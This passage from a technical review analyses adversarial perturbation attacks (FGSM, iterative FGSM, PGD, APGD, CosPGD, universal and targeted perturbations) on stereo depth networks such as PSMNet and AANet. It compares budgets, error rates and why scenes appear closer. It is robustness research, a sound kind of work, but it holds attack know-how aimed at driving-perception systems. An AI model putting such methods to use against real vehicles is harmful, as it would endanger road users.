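Wong and colleagues took 40 steps. Fewer steps did less damage, and more made little difference. For the three smaller budgets, they set α to ε/40, so a colour value reaches the limit only if all 40 steps push it the same way, and the clip function has no effect. For the budget of 0.02, they set α to ε/10, so ten steps in one direction reach the limit and the other thirty can correct the pattern.

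They chose these values after trying step sizes from ε/40 to ε. Larger steps tended to fail at the smaller budgets, probably because the perturbation's values quickly reached the limit and clipping cancelled what later steps added.

The perturbation sizes also suggest that the gradient changes considerably over the 40 steps. If the L1 figures are sums over three colours, as seems likely, the average colour value in the left view ended about 0.007 from where it started, which is the length of three and a half steps. Forty steps in random directions would move a value about five steps away on average. Many values must therefore have moved back and forth as their gradients changed sign, which is more evidence that the loss is far from linear at this budget.

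The momentum form, which Dong and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2018, smooths out some of that movement. It averages the current gradient with earlier ones and takes the sign of the average:

m(n+1) = β × m(n) + (1 − β) × g(n+1) / ‖g(n+1)‖₁

v(n+1) = clip(v(n) + α × sign(m(n+1)), −ε, ε)

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops one step with a very steep gradient from dominating the average. (The printed version of the second line also omits the running sum.) With β = 0.47, the value Wong and colleagues chose, the current gradient has a weight of 0.53 and the two before it have weights of 0.25 and 0.12. The latest four gradients together make up about 95% of the average.

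Momentum did not make the attack stronger on the network for which it was computed. On KITTI 2015, the two iterative attacks did similar damage. On KITTI 2012, at a budget of 0.02, the momentum form was weaker on all three networks:

| Network | Iterative FGSM, D1 error | Momentum form, D1 error |
|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 100% | 95.95% |
| DeepPruner | 100% | 97.95% |
| AANet | 86.07% | 66.49% |

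We can't attribute the whole difference to momentum, because the two attacks may have used different step sizes. The paper's main text gives the momentum attack a step of ε/40 at this budget, or 0.0005, while its table of settings gives 0.002, the same as for the plain iterative attack. If the text is right, the momentum attack took steps a quarter as long, which left much less room for correction and could explain a good part of the gap by itself. Momentum is usually used to help perturbations transfer to other networks, and Wong and colleagues combined it with random resizing of the images for that purpose.

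### Random starts and automatic steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common iterative attack today, and *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* gives it as the typical method in existing stereo attacks. (The name comes from minimising a loss. An attack that maximises one climbs instead.) In its usual form it differs from iterative FGSM mainly in its starting point, which is random: the attacker draws every entry of v(0) uniformly between −ε and ε. The update is

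v(n+1) = Π(v(n) + α × sign(g(n+1)))

where Π, the projection, returns the nearest perturbation that the rules allow. For the maximum norm, this means clipping each entry to the budget and each perturbed colour to the range from 0 to 1. For an L2 budget, it means scaling the whole array down until its norm fits.

The loss has many local peaks, and an attack that starts from zero perturbation always climbs the same one. With random starts, the attacker can run PGD several times and keep the most damaging result, though the running time grows in proportion to the number of runs. A random start also helps when the reference is the network's own clean prediction, because the error is then zero without a perturbation and the attack needs a nonzero error to increase.

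The PGD steps that Wong and colleagues used at small budgets are too short. A colour value that starts at −ε and should end at +ε has to change by 2ε, but 40 steps of ε/40 can change it by only ε. Unwanted noise from the random start would then remain in the final perturbation. With 40 steps, the step size α should be at least ε/20.

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced for classifiers in 2020, sets the step size α automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range, and records the most damaging perturbation found so far. At set checkpoints, it measures how often recent steps raised the loss. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the recorded perturbation. It also uses momentum. Setting the step size automatically matters when comparing stereo networks, because a step size that suits one network may not suit another,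 and a badly tuned attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

### Weighting the pixels

An attack on a classifier has only one answer per image to change, but a stereo network predicts a disparity for every pixel, and the loss is the average over all of them. An attack that maximises this average may use its perturbation budget to increase the error at pixels that are already wrong.

Suppose that one pixel has an error of 50 pixels and another has an error of 1. The smooth L1 loss has the same slope for all errors above one pixel. If a step could raise either the first error to 54 or the second to 4, raising the first would increase the loss more, by 4 instead of 3. But the first pixel already counted as wrong under D1, while raising the second error would have added a new wrong pixel (unless its true disparity is 80 or more). The smooth L1 loss also gives little weight to the pixels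 that a D1 attack most needs to change, those the network gets almost exactly right, because at an error of 0.1 pixels the slope is only a tenth of its maximum.

*CosPGD* presents a version of PGD that addresses this problem and aims for errors that spread more evenly over the image. At every step it multiplies the loss ℓ_j at pixel j by a weight:

w_j = (p_j · t_j) / (‖p_j‖₂ × ‖t_j‖₂)

The term ℓ_j is the cosine similarity between the prediction p_j and the target t_j, which are both lists of probabilities. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when no entry is nonzero in both. The attack uses PGD steps to maximise the sum of w_j × ℓ_j.

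The effect is clearest in semantic segmentation. For a pixel that shows road, the target is 100% road. If the network gives road, car and person probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, the pixel's weight is 0.997. Once the attack has changed these probabilities to 5%, 90% and 5%, the weight is 0.055. The pixel then has little further influence on the next step, which depends mainly on pixels the network still classifies correctly.

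SegPGD, an older segmentation attack, also weights the pixels, but only by whether each label is right or wrong. A predicted disparity is hardly ever exactly right, so SegPGD needs an arbitrary threshold for stereo, which CosPGD avoids by using a smooth weight.

CosPGD may reduce to ordinary PGD when applied to stereo. According to the PyPI page for the *CosPGD* code package, users pass regression targets in the same shape as the predictions, without a number of classes. For a disparity map, that means one number per pixel. The cosine similarity between two single positive numbers is always 1, whether they are 10 and 10 or 10 and 110. Turning each number into a list of probabilities first doesn't help, because the only entry in a one-entry list must be 100%. So if the code compares prediction and target within each pixel, it gives every pixel the same weight, as ordinary PGD does.

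One way around this is to compare the network's probabilities for the candidate disparities with a target list that peaks at the true one. PSMNet computes such probabilities, but a network that refines its map recurrently, such as CREStereo, may not. Anyone reporting CosPGD results for stereo should state what they compared. The results summarised on PyPI are for segmentation, where CosPGD beat the previous best attack, and for optical flow, where the cosine can vary because each pixel has two numbers.

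Even with useful weights, CosPGD may not be stronger than plain PGD on every metric. Spreading the errors should raise D1, but EPE also rises when a few pixels are extremely wrong, and plain PGD can produce such errors.

### A common tool

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because their attacks use different steps, starting points and losses. DispBench, the 2025 benchmark by Agnihotri and colleagues, runs the same attacks on different stereo networks through one code base. It includes FGSM, iterative FGSM (listed as BIM, for basic iterative method), PGD, APGD and CosPGD. It also tests networks on ordinary image corruptions such as noise and blur.

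DispBench's stereo attacks are all untargeted, meaning they increase the error in whatever direction is easiest. In a targeted attack, the attacker would choose a false disparity map, for example one with a particular car missing, and reduce the distance between the network's output and that map. The method changes only slightly, since the attacker replaces y with the false map and steps down the gradient instead of up, but producing a chosen map is probably harder than increasing the error. A high error in DispBench shows that a network's output is unreliable under attack, but not whether an attacker could make the network output a chosen disparity map.

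### How long it takes

Wong and colleagues measured the computing time on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. FGSM added 0.87 seconds per stereo pair to an ordinary run of the network. Iterative FGSM took 29.68 seconds for its 40 steps, or 0.74 seconds per step, and the momentum form took 32.23 seconds. At these speeds, attacking three networks on 40 stereo pairs at four budgets takes about seven minutes with FGSM and about four hours with the iterative attack, which is practical for research.

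Computing a perturbation for each stereo pair is too slow for a live attack. KITTI's cameras recorded ten pairs per second, so the one-step attack, FGSM, would have to run almost nine times faster to keep up, and the iterative attack almost 300 times faster. Wong and colleagues cite this as one reason to expect little harm in practice. This argument is now weaker for FGSM, because the fastest graphics cards do roughly ten times as much arithmetic per second as the card used for these timings. It also doesn't apply to perturbations that an attacker computes in advance, such as the universal ones of Berger and colleagues.

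Perturbations take longer to compute for newer networks. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so at FoundationStereo's 496 milliseconds per forward pass, 40 steps would take about a minute. Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer. At full KITTI resolution, PSMNet's stacked cost volume alone takes up about 360 megabytes in 32-bit precision, and the 3D layers after it add many more intermediate results.

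## How small a perturbation is enough?

Changing every colour value by half a grey level is enough to make more than a third of PSMNet's scored pixels wrong. AANet can withstand a perturbation about ten times as large from the same attack. The size needed depends on the network, the attack and how large an error counts as failure.

The main measurements come from the attacks by Wong and colleagues on 40 KITTI 2015 pairs. AANet's images were slightly smaller than the other networks', at 252 by 636 pixels, which hardly matters. These are the D1 errors, in percent, before the attack and at the smallest and largest budgets:

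| Network | Clean | One step, 0.002 | One step, 0.02 | 40 steps, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.33 | 4.18 | 42.09 | about 87 |
| DeepPruner | 1.15 | 5.93 | 59.86 | 100 |
| PSMNet | 3.27 | 38.11 | 97.33 | 100 |

At the smallest budget, a single step multiplied the error by about 12 for PSMNet, 5 for DeepPruner and 3 for AANet. AANet did about as badly at the largest budget as PSMNet at the smallest. Taking 40 steps narrowed the gap considerably. At a budget of 0.02, AANet still got about one pixel in eight right, while the other two networks got none.

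Accuracy on clean images didn't predict this order. DeepPruner was the most accurate of the three networks but was less robust than AANet. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a good benchmark score doesn't imply robustness.

### Random noise

When Wong and colleagues added uniform and Gaussian noise as a control, all three D1 errors stayed close to their clean values, even at 0.02. This suggests that the networks don't fail on just any degraded image.

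At the same budget, the one-step attack changes the image more than random noise does. It moves practically every colour value by the full budget, while uniform noise moves values by half the budget on average, and this Gaussian noise by only a fifth. But the attack raised PSMNet's error more even when it changed the image less. Uniform noise at 0.02 changes colour values by 0.01 on average, five times as much as the one-step attack at 0.002. The noise left the error near 3%, while the attack raised it to 38%.

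### PSMNet at all four budgets

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, attacked PSMNet on the same benchmark at every budget to test a defence. Wong and Soatto co-authored both this paper and the 2020 one, so it is not an independent check. Without the defence, the one-step D1 errors at 0.002 and 0.02 agree with the 2020 figures to within 0.01 percentage points, so the scores at the two budgets in between should fill the gap in the table above. The iterative attack in the 2025 paper is PGD.

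| Budget | Grey levels | One step, D1 (%) | One step, EPE (pixels) | PGD, D1 (%) | PGD, EPE (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 38.12 | 3.01 | 39.24 | 6.83 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 74.71 | 5.05 | 85.31 | 63.97 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 90.49 | 8.49 | 98.64 | 131.66 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 97.33 | 14.83 | 99.99 | 161.70 |

The two attacks have fairly similar effects on D1 but very different effects on EPE. At a budget of 0.005, the average error is 5 pixels under the one-step attack and 64 pixels, a tenth of the image's width, under PGD. PGD's average error also grows abruptly, rising ninefold between 0.002 and 0.005, whereas the one-step attack's rises only fivefold over the whole range of budgets.

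The root-mean-square errors in the same study help explain the difference. The one-step attack at 0.002 produces a root-mean-square error of 3.49 pixels and a mean error of 3.01, so the standard deviation is only about 1.8 pixels. The attack shifts most of the map by a moderate amount, leaving many pixels just above or just below D1's 3-pixel threshold. The 38% score would probably have been much higher with a threshold of 2 pixels and much lower with one of 5.

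PGD at the same budget has a root-mean-square error of 17.03 pixels, two and a half times its mean error, because some pixels are wildly wrong and many are barely affected. The two attacks therefore do different kinds of damage, even though their D1 scores at this budget are close (38.12% against 39.24%). The comparison may also understate what an iterative attack can do. If Lao and colleagues kept the step sizes of the 2020 study, the steps were too short to fully use the smallest budget.

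The smallest change that an 8-bit image file can store is one grey level, or 0.0039. The table has no one-step result for a perturbation of that size, but linear interpolation between the scores at 0.002 and 0.005 gives a D1 error of about 62%. So a one-step attack that changes the image by one grey level would probably make more than half of PSMNet's scored pixels wrong.

### The budget for a given error

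Suppose that failure means a D1 error of 10%, or a more drastic 50%. The published scores put the necessary budget in these ranges:

| Network | Attack | Budget for 10% | Budget for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | one step | below 0.002 | 0.002 to 0.005 |
| PSMNet | iterative | below 0.002 | 0.002 to 0.005 |
| DeepPruner | one step | 0.002 to 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| DeepPruner | iterative | below 0.02 | below 0.02 |
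| AANet | one step | 0.002 to 0.02 | above 0.02 |
| AANet | iterative | below 0.02 | below 0.02 |

The ranges assume that the error always grows with the budget, which is true of every score in the two tables above.

For PSMNet, interpolation gives a 50% point of about 0.003 for either attack, or roughly three quarters of a grey level. The 10% point is probably higher than the 0.0004 (a tenth of a grey level) given by a straight line from the clean score. D1 hardly changes while errors grow from a fraction of a pixel to just under 3 pixels, so the curve is likely to start out flat.

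The ranges for the other two networks are wide. Linear interpolation between the one-step scores would put the 10% point near 0.003 for DeepPruner and 0.005 for AANet, about one grey level for each. I would not rely on these estimates, because at 0.005 the same method gives a D1 error of 48% for PSMNet, while the measured value is 75%.

The perturbation budget needed to make a network fail can depend more on the definition of failure than on the network. If failure means an average error of 10 pixels, the one-step attack on PSMNet needs a budget of about 0.012, while PGD needs a little over 0.002. If it means a D1 error of 50%, the two attacks need almost the same budget. PGD's advantage over the one-step attack therefore depends on the error measure.

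All these budgets are upper limits on what an attacker needs, because a better attack may succeed with a smaller perturbation. In the table, a single step at 0.02 that follows the gradient of the disparity error fails to make half of AANet's pixels wrong, but this apparent resistance is partly specific to that loss function. In *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks*, the standard one-step attack gave AANet a D1 error of 34.36% on KITTI 2015. Adding a term that drives the left and right features apart raised the D1 error to 65.41% and the average error from 2.91 to 21.51 pixels.

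How well the word "imperceptible" fits also depends on the budget. It is well justified for PSMNet, since hardly anyone could see a change of one grey level or less. It is less justified for AANet, whose error of about 87% came at a budget of five grey levels, which might be visible in a smooth sky.

### Other test images

Forty street scenes are a small sample, but the 40-step attack at 0.02 did almost the same damage on the 34 pairs from KITTI 2012, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. The match is weaker evidence about other kinds of scene, because both KITTI editions show streets filmed from the same sort of car.

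Rendered images provide a better test of that. On Scene Flow, *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* reports these D1 errors for attacks that use only the disparity loss:

| Network | Clean | One step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 5.25% | 46.90% | 88.78% |
| DeepPruner | 19.69% | 74.17% | 99.99% |

On Scene Flow, AANet is again more robust than DeepPruner, and the iterative attack again does far more damage than the single-step attack. Scene Flow has a true disparity for every pixel, so gaps in KITTI's laser measurements can't explain this pattern. DeepPruner's error on Scene Flow is already high without an attack, so its one-step score somewhat overstates the attack's effect.

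### Changing only one image

An attacker may control only one of the two cameras. Wong and colleagues tested this case by perturbing one image and leaving the other unchanged. These attacks were generally weaker than attacks on both images, but they were almost as strong against PSMNet. With a one-step attack, perturbing the left image alone produced a D1 error of 96.98%, compared with 97.33% for both images.

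Because D1 was already close to its maximum, the two scores may understate the difference in error measured in pixels. It is more informative to compare attacks with the same sum of absolute changes, such as changing one image by 0.02 and changing both by 0.01. When both images were changed by 0.01, PSMNet's D1 error was 90.49%, lower than when only the left image was changed by 0.02.

If the loss had the same average slope in both views, the linear approximation would predict the same effect for the left-only attack at 0.02 and the two-image attack at 0.01. The left-only attack had a larger effect, which suggests that PSMNet's output is more sensitive to the left image. This is plausible because the disparity map describes the left view, and PSMNet's stacked cost volume passes the left features on to later layers. But the approximation is poor at these budgets, so this is only weak evidence.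 An attack on the right image alone, scored by EPE, would directly test whether the output is more sensitive to the left image.

Protecting one camera's data therefore does not protect PSMNet's output if an attacker can alter the other camera's data.

### Do newer networks need larger perturbations?

PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet date from 2018 to 2020, and stereo networks have improved a great deal since then. They may not have become harder to fool, though, since DeepPruner had low error on clean images and was still vulnerable. A proper comparison would run the same well-tuned iterative attack on old and new networks, on the same images, at several perturbation budgets down to a fraction of a grey level.

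DispBench, the 2025 benchmark introduced above, runs the same attacks on every network at 8/255, or eight grey levels. It covers the attention-based STTR, a lighter version of it, and older convolutional networks such as GWCNet, which correlates feature vectors in groups and aggregates the results with 3D convolutions. This allows a ranking at that budget but doesn't show where each network starts to fail, and two networks that both collapse at eight grey levels may still differ greatly at one. PSMNet and DeepPruner already had every scored pixel wrong at the largest budget in the 2020 study, and DispBench's budget is about one and a half times that.

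A single-step test would be even more misleading, because it can make a vulnerable network look robust. CREStereo (2022) had a D1 error of 7.74% on Scene Flow under the standard one-step attack, but 82.36% under the iterative one.

There are no known white-box tests of imperceptible perturbations on the networks that matter most today: RAFT-Stereo, FoundationStereo and IGEV-Stereo, a 2023 network that combines 3D aggregation with recurrent refinement. Such tests may exist, but they are not part of the standard literature on attacks. The available evidence comes from related experiments.

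*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* comes closest in its choice of networks. It includes white-box attacks on nine, from PSMNet to RAFT-Stereo and the more recent Monster and Mocha. But these attacks optimise a visible patch of 150 by 300 pixels, about 9% of the image. Pixels inside the patch can take any colour, and pixels outside it don't change. The study measures errors only within the patch. A network could do badly on this test and still withstand a faint change to the whole image, or the other way round.

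Faint perturbations also work against networks built for related tasks. Schmalfuss and colleagues needed a root-mean-square change of only 1.3 grey levels to defeat RAFT, the optical flow network on which RAFT-Stereo is based. Hasenbalg extended this kind of attack to RAFT-3D, a relative of RAFT that estimates the motion of points in three dimensions, and found the same vulnerability with invisible or barely visible perturbations. Recurrent refinement and correlation between features therefore don't protect a network by themselves. Stereo networks have the advantage of searching only along a single row, which leaves fewer wrong matches to choose from, but RAFT-Stereo is still unlikely to resist an attack that works on both of its relatives.

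FoundationStereo is harder to judge because it also uses features from Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates depth from a single photograph. Depth Anything V2 builds on DINOv2, a large image network trained on unlabelled pictures. Lao and colleagues attacked single-image depth estimators that used two sizes of DINOv2, applying ten steps of PGD at 8/255 to indoor photographs. The root-mean-square depth error rose by around 60% in both cases, from 0.396 to 0.645 metres for the smaller version and from 0.373 to 0.588 metres for the larger one.

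That is mild compared with PSMNet, whose average disparity error reached 161.70 pixels at a smaller perturbation budget. Features of this kind might therefore steady a stereo network when its matching fails. But the result calls for caution, because a ten-step attack is fairly weak and an indoor scene is only a few metres deep, which limits how wrong a plausible estimate can be. FoundationStereo also combines these features with an ordinary comparison of the two images, and an attacker can target whichever part is easier to disturb.

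Finding out would not take much computing time. A 40-step attack on FoundationStereo takes about a minute per stereo pair, so attacking 40 pairs at four perturbation budgets would take less than three hours.

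## What happens to the apparent scene?

At the smallest perturbation limit, the worst errors are local. Wong and colleagues show a street scene in which a one-step attack with a limit of 0.002 makes PSMNet place the top left corner much too close, while the rest of the disparity map looks about right. At 0.02, the same attack distorts the whole scene. They suggest that small perturbations succeed first in areas with little to match, such as sky, evenly coloured surfaces and foliage, because the output there depends on what the network learned in training.

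The rest of the map may be less accurate than it looks, because a disparity error of a few pixels barely shows in a colour picture of the map. Over all the test images, this attack made 38% of PSMNet's scored pixels wrong.

Iterative attacks at 0.02 also alter the disparities predicted for textured surfaces, where matching alone should be enough to determine disparity. In Wong and colleagues' published maps, cars and people keep recognisable outlines but get the wrong disparities, even when the attack changes only one of the two images. Their explanation is that a textured object has a unique match, which preserves its shape, while the learned part of the network fills in false values. They did not test this, and it isn't obvious how correct matches could preserve the shape without also giving the correct disparity. The network may instead take the outlines from edges in the left image, which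 a faint perturbation leaves in place, but this is also untested.

Some attacks erase the outlines of objects. In an example from *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks*, the standard iterative attack on AANet leaves some objects in a rendered scene recognisable, but the version that also increases the difference between the left and right features leaves no visible structure.

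### A hundred metres becomes four

Berger and colleagues counted how often each disparity occurred in the networks' output for KITTI 2015, before and after they added a universal perturbation (one pair of arrays used for every scene). They computed this perturbation for AANet, apparently with a budget of 0.02. The most common disparity rose from about 2 to about 50 pixels in all three networks, and PSMNet's output had a second peak near 110 pixels. Perturbations computed for DeepPruner or PSMNet produced peaks near 40 and 60 pixels.

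To convert these numbers to metres, we need the focal length in pixels of the resized image. KITTI's cameras have a focal length of about 721 pixels at the full width of 1,240 pixels, and a baseline of 0.54 metres. Berger and colleagues shrank the images to a width of 640 pixels, so the focal length becomes

721 × 640 / 1,240 ≈ 372 pixels

and f × B is about 201 pixel-metres.

| Disparity in the resized image | Depth | Depth with the full-size focal length (wrong) |
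|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 100 m | 195 m |
| 40 pixels | 5.0 m | 9.7 m |
| 50 pixels | 4.0 m | 7.8 m |
| 60 pixels | 3.3 m | 6.5 m |
| 110 pixels | 1.8 m | 3.5 m |

The last column is wrong because it mixes two units. Shrinking an image to about half its width roughly halves every disparity, although nothing in the scene has moved. The focal length has to shrink by the same factor, or every depth comes out almost twice as large as it should be. The change in height doesn't matter, since disparity is horizontal.

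The first row is only approximate. A peak at 1.5 pixels would mean 134 metres, and one at 2.5 pixels would mean 80.

Not everything in the scene moved to 4 metres. A peak is the most common value, not the average, and about half of AANet's scored pixels stayed within the D1 tolerance under this perturbation. The original peak at 2 pixels probably consists largely of sky and distant background, because the road in front of the car has much larger disparities. Most likely, much of the background turned into a false surface about 4 metres away, while many nearer objects stayed roughly where they were.

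Perturbations computed separately for each stereo pair have a similar effect. In *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks*, the standard one-step attack moved the peak from 0 to about 30 pixels, and the version with the feature term moved it to about 40. With iterative attacks, the shifts were about 30 pixels without the feature term and 180 with it. On full-size KITTI images, 180 pixels corresponds to 2.2 metres, and to less on smaller images.

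### Why does the scene move closer?

Berger and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the dataset on which they computed the perturbations, and they leave the question to later work. However, attacks on individual stereo pairs show the same bias without using a training set, which is evidence against this explanation.

The way these attacks measure error may be enough to explain why distant points appear too close. A point with a true disparity of 2 pixels can be at most 2 pixels too low, since these networks don't output negative disparities, but it can be almost 190 pixels too high. D1 counts only errors of more than 3 pixels, so such a point can count as wrong only if it appears too close. An attack that maximises the error in pixels can therefore cause far more error by raising small disparities than by lowering them.

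The final averaging step in networks such as PSMNet pushes the same way. If an attack makes the network completely unsure about a pixel, so that all 192 candidates are equally probable, the average is 95.5 pixels whatever the true disparity. Partial doubt is enough to cause a large error. If three quarters of the probability stays on 2 pixels and the rest spreads evenly, the output is

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 95.5 ≈ 25 pixels

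which moves the point from 100 metres to 8.

Nobody appears to have tested either explanation. One test would be to maximise the error in metres instead of pixels, which favours making things look too far away. If the scene still appeared closer, the averaging step would be the more likely cause.

The direction of the depth error matters for safety. A car that detects a false surface 4 metres ahead may brake hard for no reason, which is dangerous in traffic but different from driving into an obstacle missing from the depth map.

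### Trees, roads and cars

To see which objects suffer most, Berger and colleagues labelled the KITTI 2015 images with a segmentation network and computed AANet's D1 error for each class under its own universal perturbation:

| Class | D1 error |
|---|---|
| Sky | 72.96% |
| Vegetation | 58.52% |
| Car | 16.82% |
| Truck | 14.19% |

Buildings, vegetation, sky and road were the most vulnerable classes, and cars, people, poles and traffic signs were the least vulnerable. The pattern was similar for all three networks.

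The figure for sky deserves little weight because KITTI has hardly any ground truth there. If Berger and colleagues scored the classes in the usual way, most of the "sky" pixels must be wires, leaves and roof edges that the segmentation network labelled as sky.

Berger and colleagues conjecture that the vulnerable classes are the uniform ones, where the network relies on what it learned and the perturbation corrupts that knowledge. This fits the road better than vegetation, which has plenty of texture, although its repeating patterns can also make matches ambiguous.

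The area each class covers could also explain these results. The attack maximises an average over all pixels, and road, buildings, trees and sky fill most of a street image, so damaging them raises the average much more than damaging a traffic sign. The four most vulnerable classes are all large, while the four least vulnerable usually cover only a small part of the image. Computing a perturbation to maximise the error on cars alone would help separate the two explanations. If the error stayed low, texture would be the better explanation. Until someone does this, the low error for cars shows that this attack had little effect on them, but not that they are hard to attack.

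### White walls and bright sky

Wong and colleagues also noticed that the perturbations are much fainter on white walls and bright sky than on other colours, including uniform black. They suggest that white, at the top of the colour range, produces such strong responses inside the network that a small change is enough to corrupt the output, but they leave the analysis to future work.

In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) saw the same effect in a network that estimates depth from a single photograph. They also point out a problem with the explanation, since the perturbations on black vehicles are large even though black is at the other end of the colour range.

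Faint areas in the one-step attack's perturbation may simply be places where the attack couldn't make a larger change. The attack changes practically every colour value by the full budget, whether or not a smaller change would do, so a faint area isn't evidence that a small change was enough. If a value is already 1, a program that keeps colours in the valid range cancels any increase. Overexposed sky often reaches exactly 1, while black paint in a photograph rarely reaches exactly 0, which would explain why black behaves differently.

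The shortfall of about 5% in the L1 size of the one-step perturbation, mentioned earlier, is compatible with this. We would expect that shortfall if a tenth of the colour values were at the limit and the program cancelled half of their changes. Counting the saturated values in the test images would be an easy check.

### Can an attacker choose the false scene?

The stereo attacks above are untargeted, as are those in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*. A real attacker might want the network to produce a specific false scene, such as an empty road where there is a cyclist.

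For single photographs, Wong, Cicek and Soatto showed that this is possible. They mainly attacked Monodepth2, a network trained on KITTI, and minimised the relative difference between its output and a chosen depth map d_t:

‖f(x + v) − d_t‖₁ / d_t

An earlier attack on segmentation networks also pushed the output away from the original prediction. For depth, this extra push hurt the attack because it drove the output past the target.

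With a perturbation budget of 0.02, they could make the whole scene appear 10% closer or farther with a remaining error of about 0.5%. Even a change of 45% left an error of less than 2%, though the results varied more between images. They also mirrored scenes from left to right, replaced a street full of cars with an open road, and removed individual pedestrians and cyclists. In some examples they moved a vehicle upwards by about 42% of the image, so that it seemed to fly.

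The attack had limited control over the apparent scene. When it tried to turn a street scene upside down, an error of about 15% remained, and parts of the cars stayed at the bottom. The network still placed the lower half closer when the researchers gave it photographs that really were upside down, so it had evidently learned that the road is at the bottom. People and traffic signs were harder to move than vehicles. When the target was 10% closer or farther, the remaining error was about 6% for people and signs and 1% for vehicles. The error would have been about 10% with no movement, so the attack moved people and signs less than halfway to the target.

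An attacker doesn't always have to alter the object itself. When the researchers allowed changes only outside a person's outline, parts of the person still disappeared from the depth map.

Wong, Cicek and Soatto also tested these perturbations on viewers, which the stereo studies did not do. They showed 28 people 40 pairs of images, half of which included a perturbed copy at a budget of 0.02, and asked whether the two images were the same. On average, people spotted one of the 20 perturbed copies. The L1 size of such perturbations was 0.016 for a 10% change of scale and 0.033 for a mirrored scene. The iterative stereo attack on PSMNet, at about 0.02 for each view, is within that range, so it may be similarly hard to see. The one-step attack, at 0.057, is well above it.

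Berger and colleagues argue that stereo gives an attacker less freedom than a single image does. Many different scenes could produce the same photograph, so nothing in it contradicts a false depth map. A stereo pair contains evidence against a false map wherever there is texture. If the map wrongly places a brick wall at 4 metres, the bricks at the corresponding positions in the two images won't match.

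That argument shows that a false map can be detected, but it doesn't show that an attacker can't produce one. Someone could catch the error by shifting the right image according to the map and comparing it with the left, but the networks under attack don't reject their own output on this basis. The iterative attacks already make them produce maps that contradict good evidence on textured surfaces. It is still unknown how precisely an attacker can control the result.

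Optical flow is the closest comparison because it also matches two images. The attack by Schmalfuss and colleagues described earlier moved RAFT's output 89% of the way to "no motion" with a change of 1.3 grey levels. Reversing every motion was harder. The same size of change moved the output only 71% of the way to that target, from about 65 pixels away to 18.84. Schmalfuss and colleagues came close to various targets, including more complicated ones, with a plainly visible change of about 25 grey levels. Matching two images therefore doesn't prevent targeted control, but a detailed false scene may need a perturbation too large to hide.

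Nobody appears to have published a targeted attack on a stereo network with an imperceptible perturbation. The untargeted results are a poor substitute, because hiding an object requires lowering its disparity, and the measured shifts mostly raise it. For example, if a car is 10 metres away and the background behind it is at 40 metres, their disparities in the resized images are 20 and 5 pixels. To remove the car, an attacker would have to lower the disparity by 15 pixels across the whole car and leave everything around it unchanged. Cars are also among the classes that the universal perturbations affect least.

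Attacks that use visible changes have come closer to this goal. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes patches that vanish from the depth map, and *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that blends an object into its background.

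## Why does a small change break the matching?

Textured surfaces should be hard to attack, because two images are enough to work out their depth without any training. Wong and colleagues were therefore surprised that faint perturbations could change the depth a network estimates for them. Berger and colleagues found it even more surprising that such perturbations work across different networks.

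### Do the images still contain the correct match?

The simplest matching method slides a patch of the left image along a row of the right image and picks the position with the smallest average difference in colour values. An attacker who can change each colour value in both images by up to ε can raise the average difference at the correct position by at most 2ε and lower it at a wrong position by at most 2ε. The method therefore still picks the correct position if, on the clean images, the average difference at every wrong position is more than 4ε larger than at the correct one.

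At a budget of 0.02, the threshold of 4ε is about 20 grey levels. In a patch of foliage whose brightness has a standard deviation of 30 grey levels, two unrelated positions differ by about 34 grey levels on average, if the values follow a normal distribution. The attacker therefore can't make a distant wrong position look better than the correct one. Positions right next to the correct one differ by less, so the method may be off by a pixel or so. In a patch of sky that varies by one or two grey levels, the attacker could make almost any position the best match. At a budget of 0.002, the threshold drops to 2 grey levels, and even faint texture is enough to prevent this.

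On well-textured surfaces, the attacked images still contain the correct match. Running a hand-designed algorithm on the perturbed pairs would test this directly, but the stereo attack papers don't appear to include this test. In the related task of optical flow, *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) found that classical methods withstood attacks that badly degraded the output of some neural networks, though those attacks used visible patches.

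A stereo network compares learned feature vectors rather than colours, and it is trained only to produce vectors that lead to the right disparity on ordinary image pairs. This training doesn't limit how far a vector may move when the colours change by a few grey levels in a pattern that no camera produces.

### What happens to the features?

To measure how far the vectors move, Berger and colleagues ran clean and perturbed images through each network's encoder, the feature-extraction layers that both views share. After every layer, they computed the correlation between the clean and perturbed features. With the universal perturbation for AANet, the correlation fell from 1 to 0.76 through AANet's encoder.

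A feature correlation of 0.76 is a large change for such a small perturbation of the input. If an image's colour values have a standard deviation of 60 grey levels, adding an unrelated pattern of 5 grey levels (a budget of 0.02) leaves a correlation of 0.996 with the original. That pattern is about 8% as large as the image's variation, whereas a correlation of 0.76 corresponds to an unrelated disturbance 86% as large as the features' variation. The perturbation would therefore have grown about tenfold relative to the signal.

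This alone would not break the matching, because the vectors for a scene point could move in the same way in both views and still agree. Berger and colleagues therefore also compared the left and right features at truly corresponding points. These stayed well correlated throughout the encoder on clean pairs, but became less and less alike in the later layers on perturbed pairs. The pattern held for all three networks and for perturbations computed on each of them.

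In AANet, the correlation partly recovered between layers 20 and 30, where the network uses deformable convolutions. Berger and colleagues suspected that these filters help avoid the disturbance, and tested this by retraining networks with and without them.

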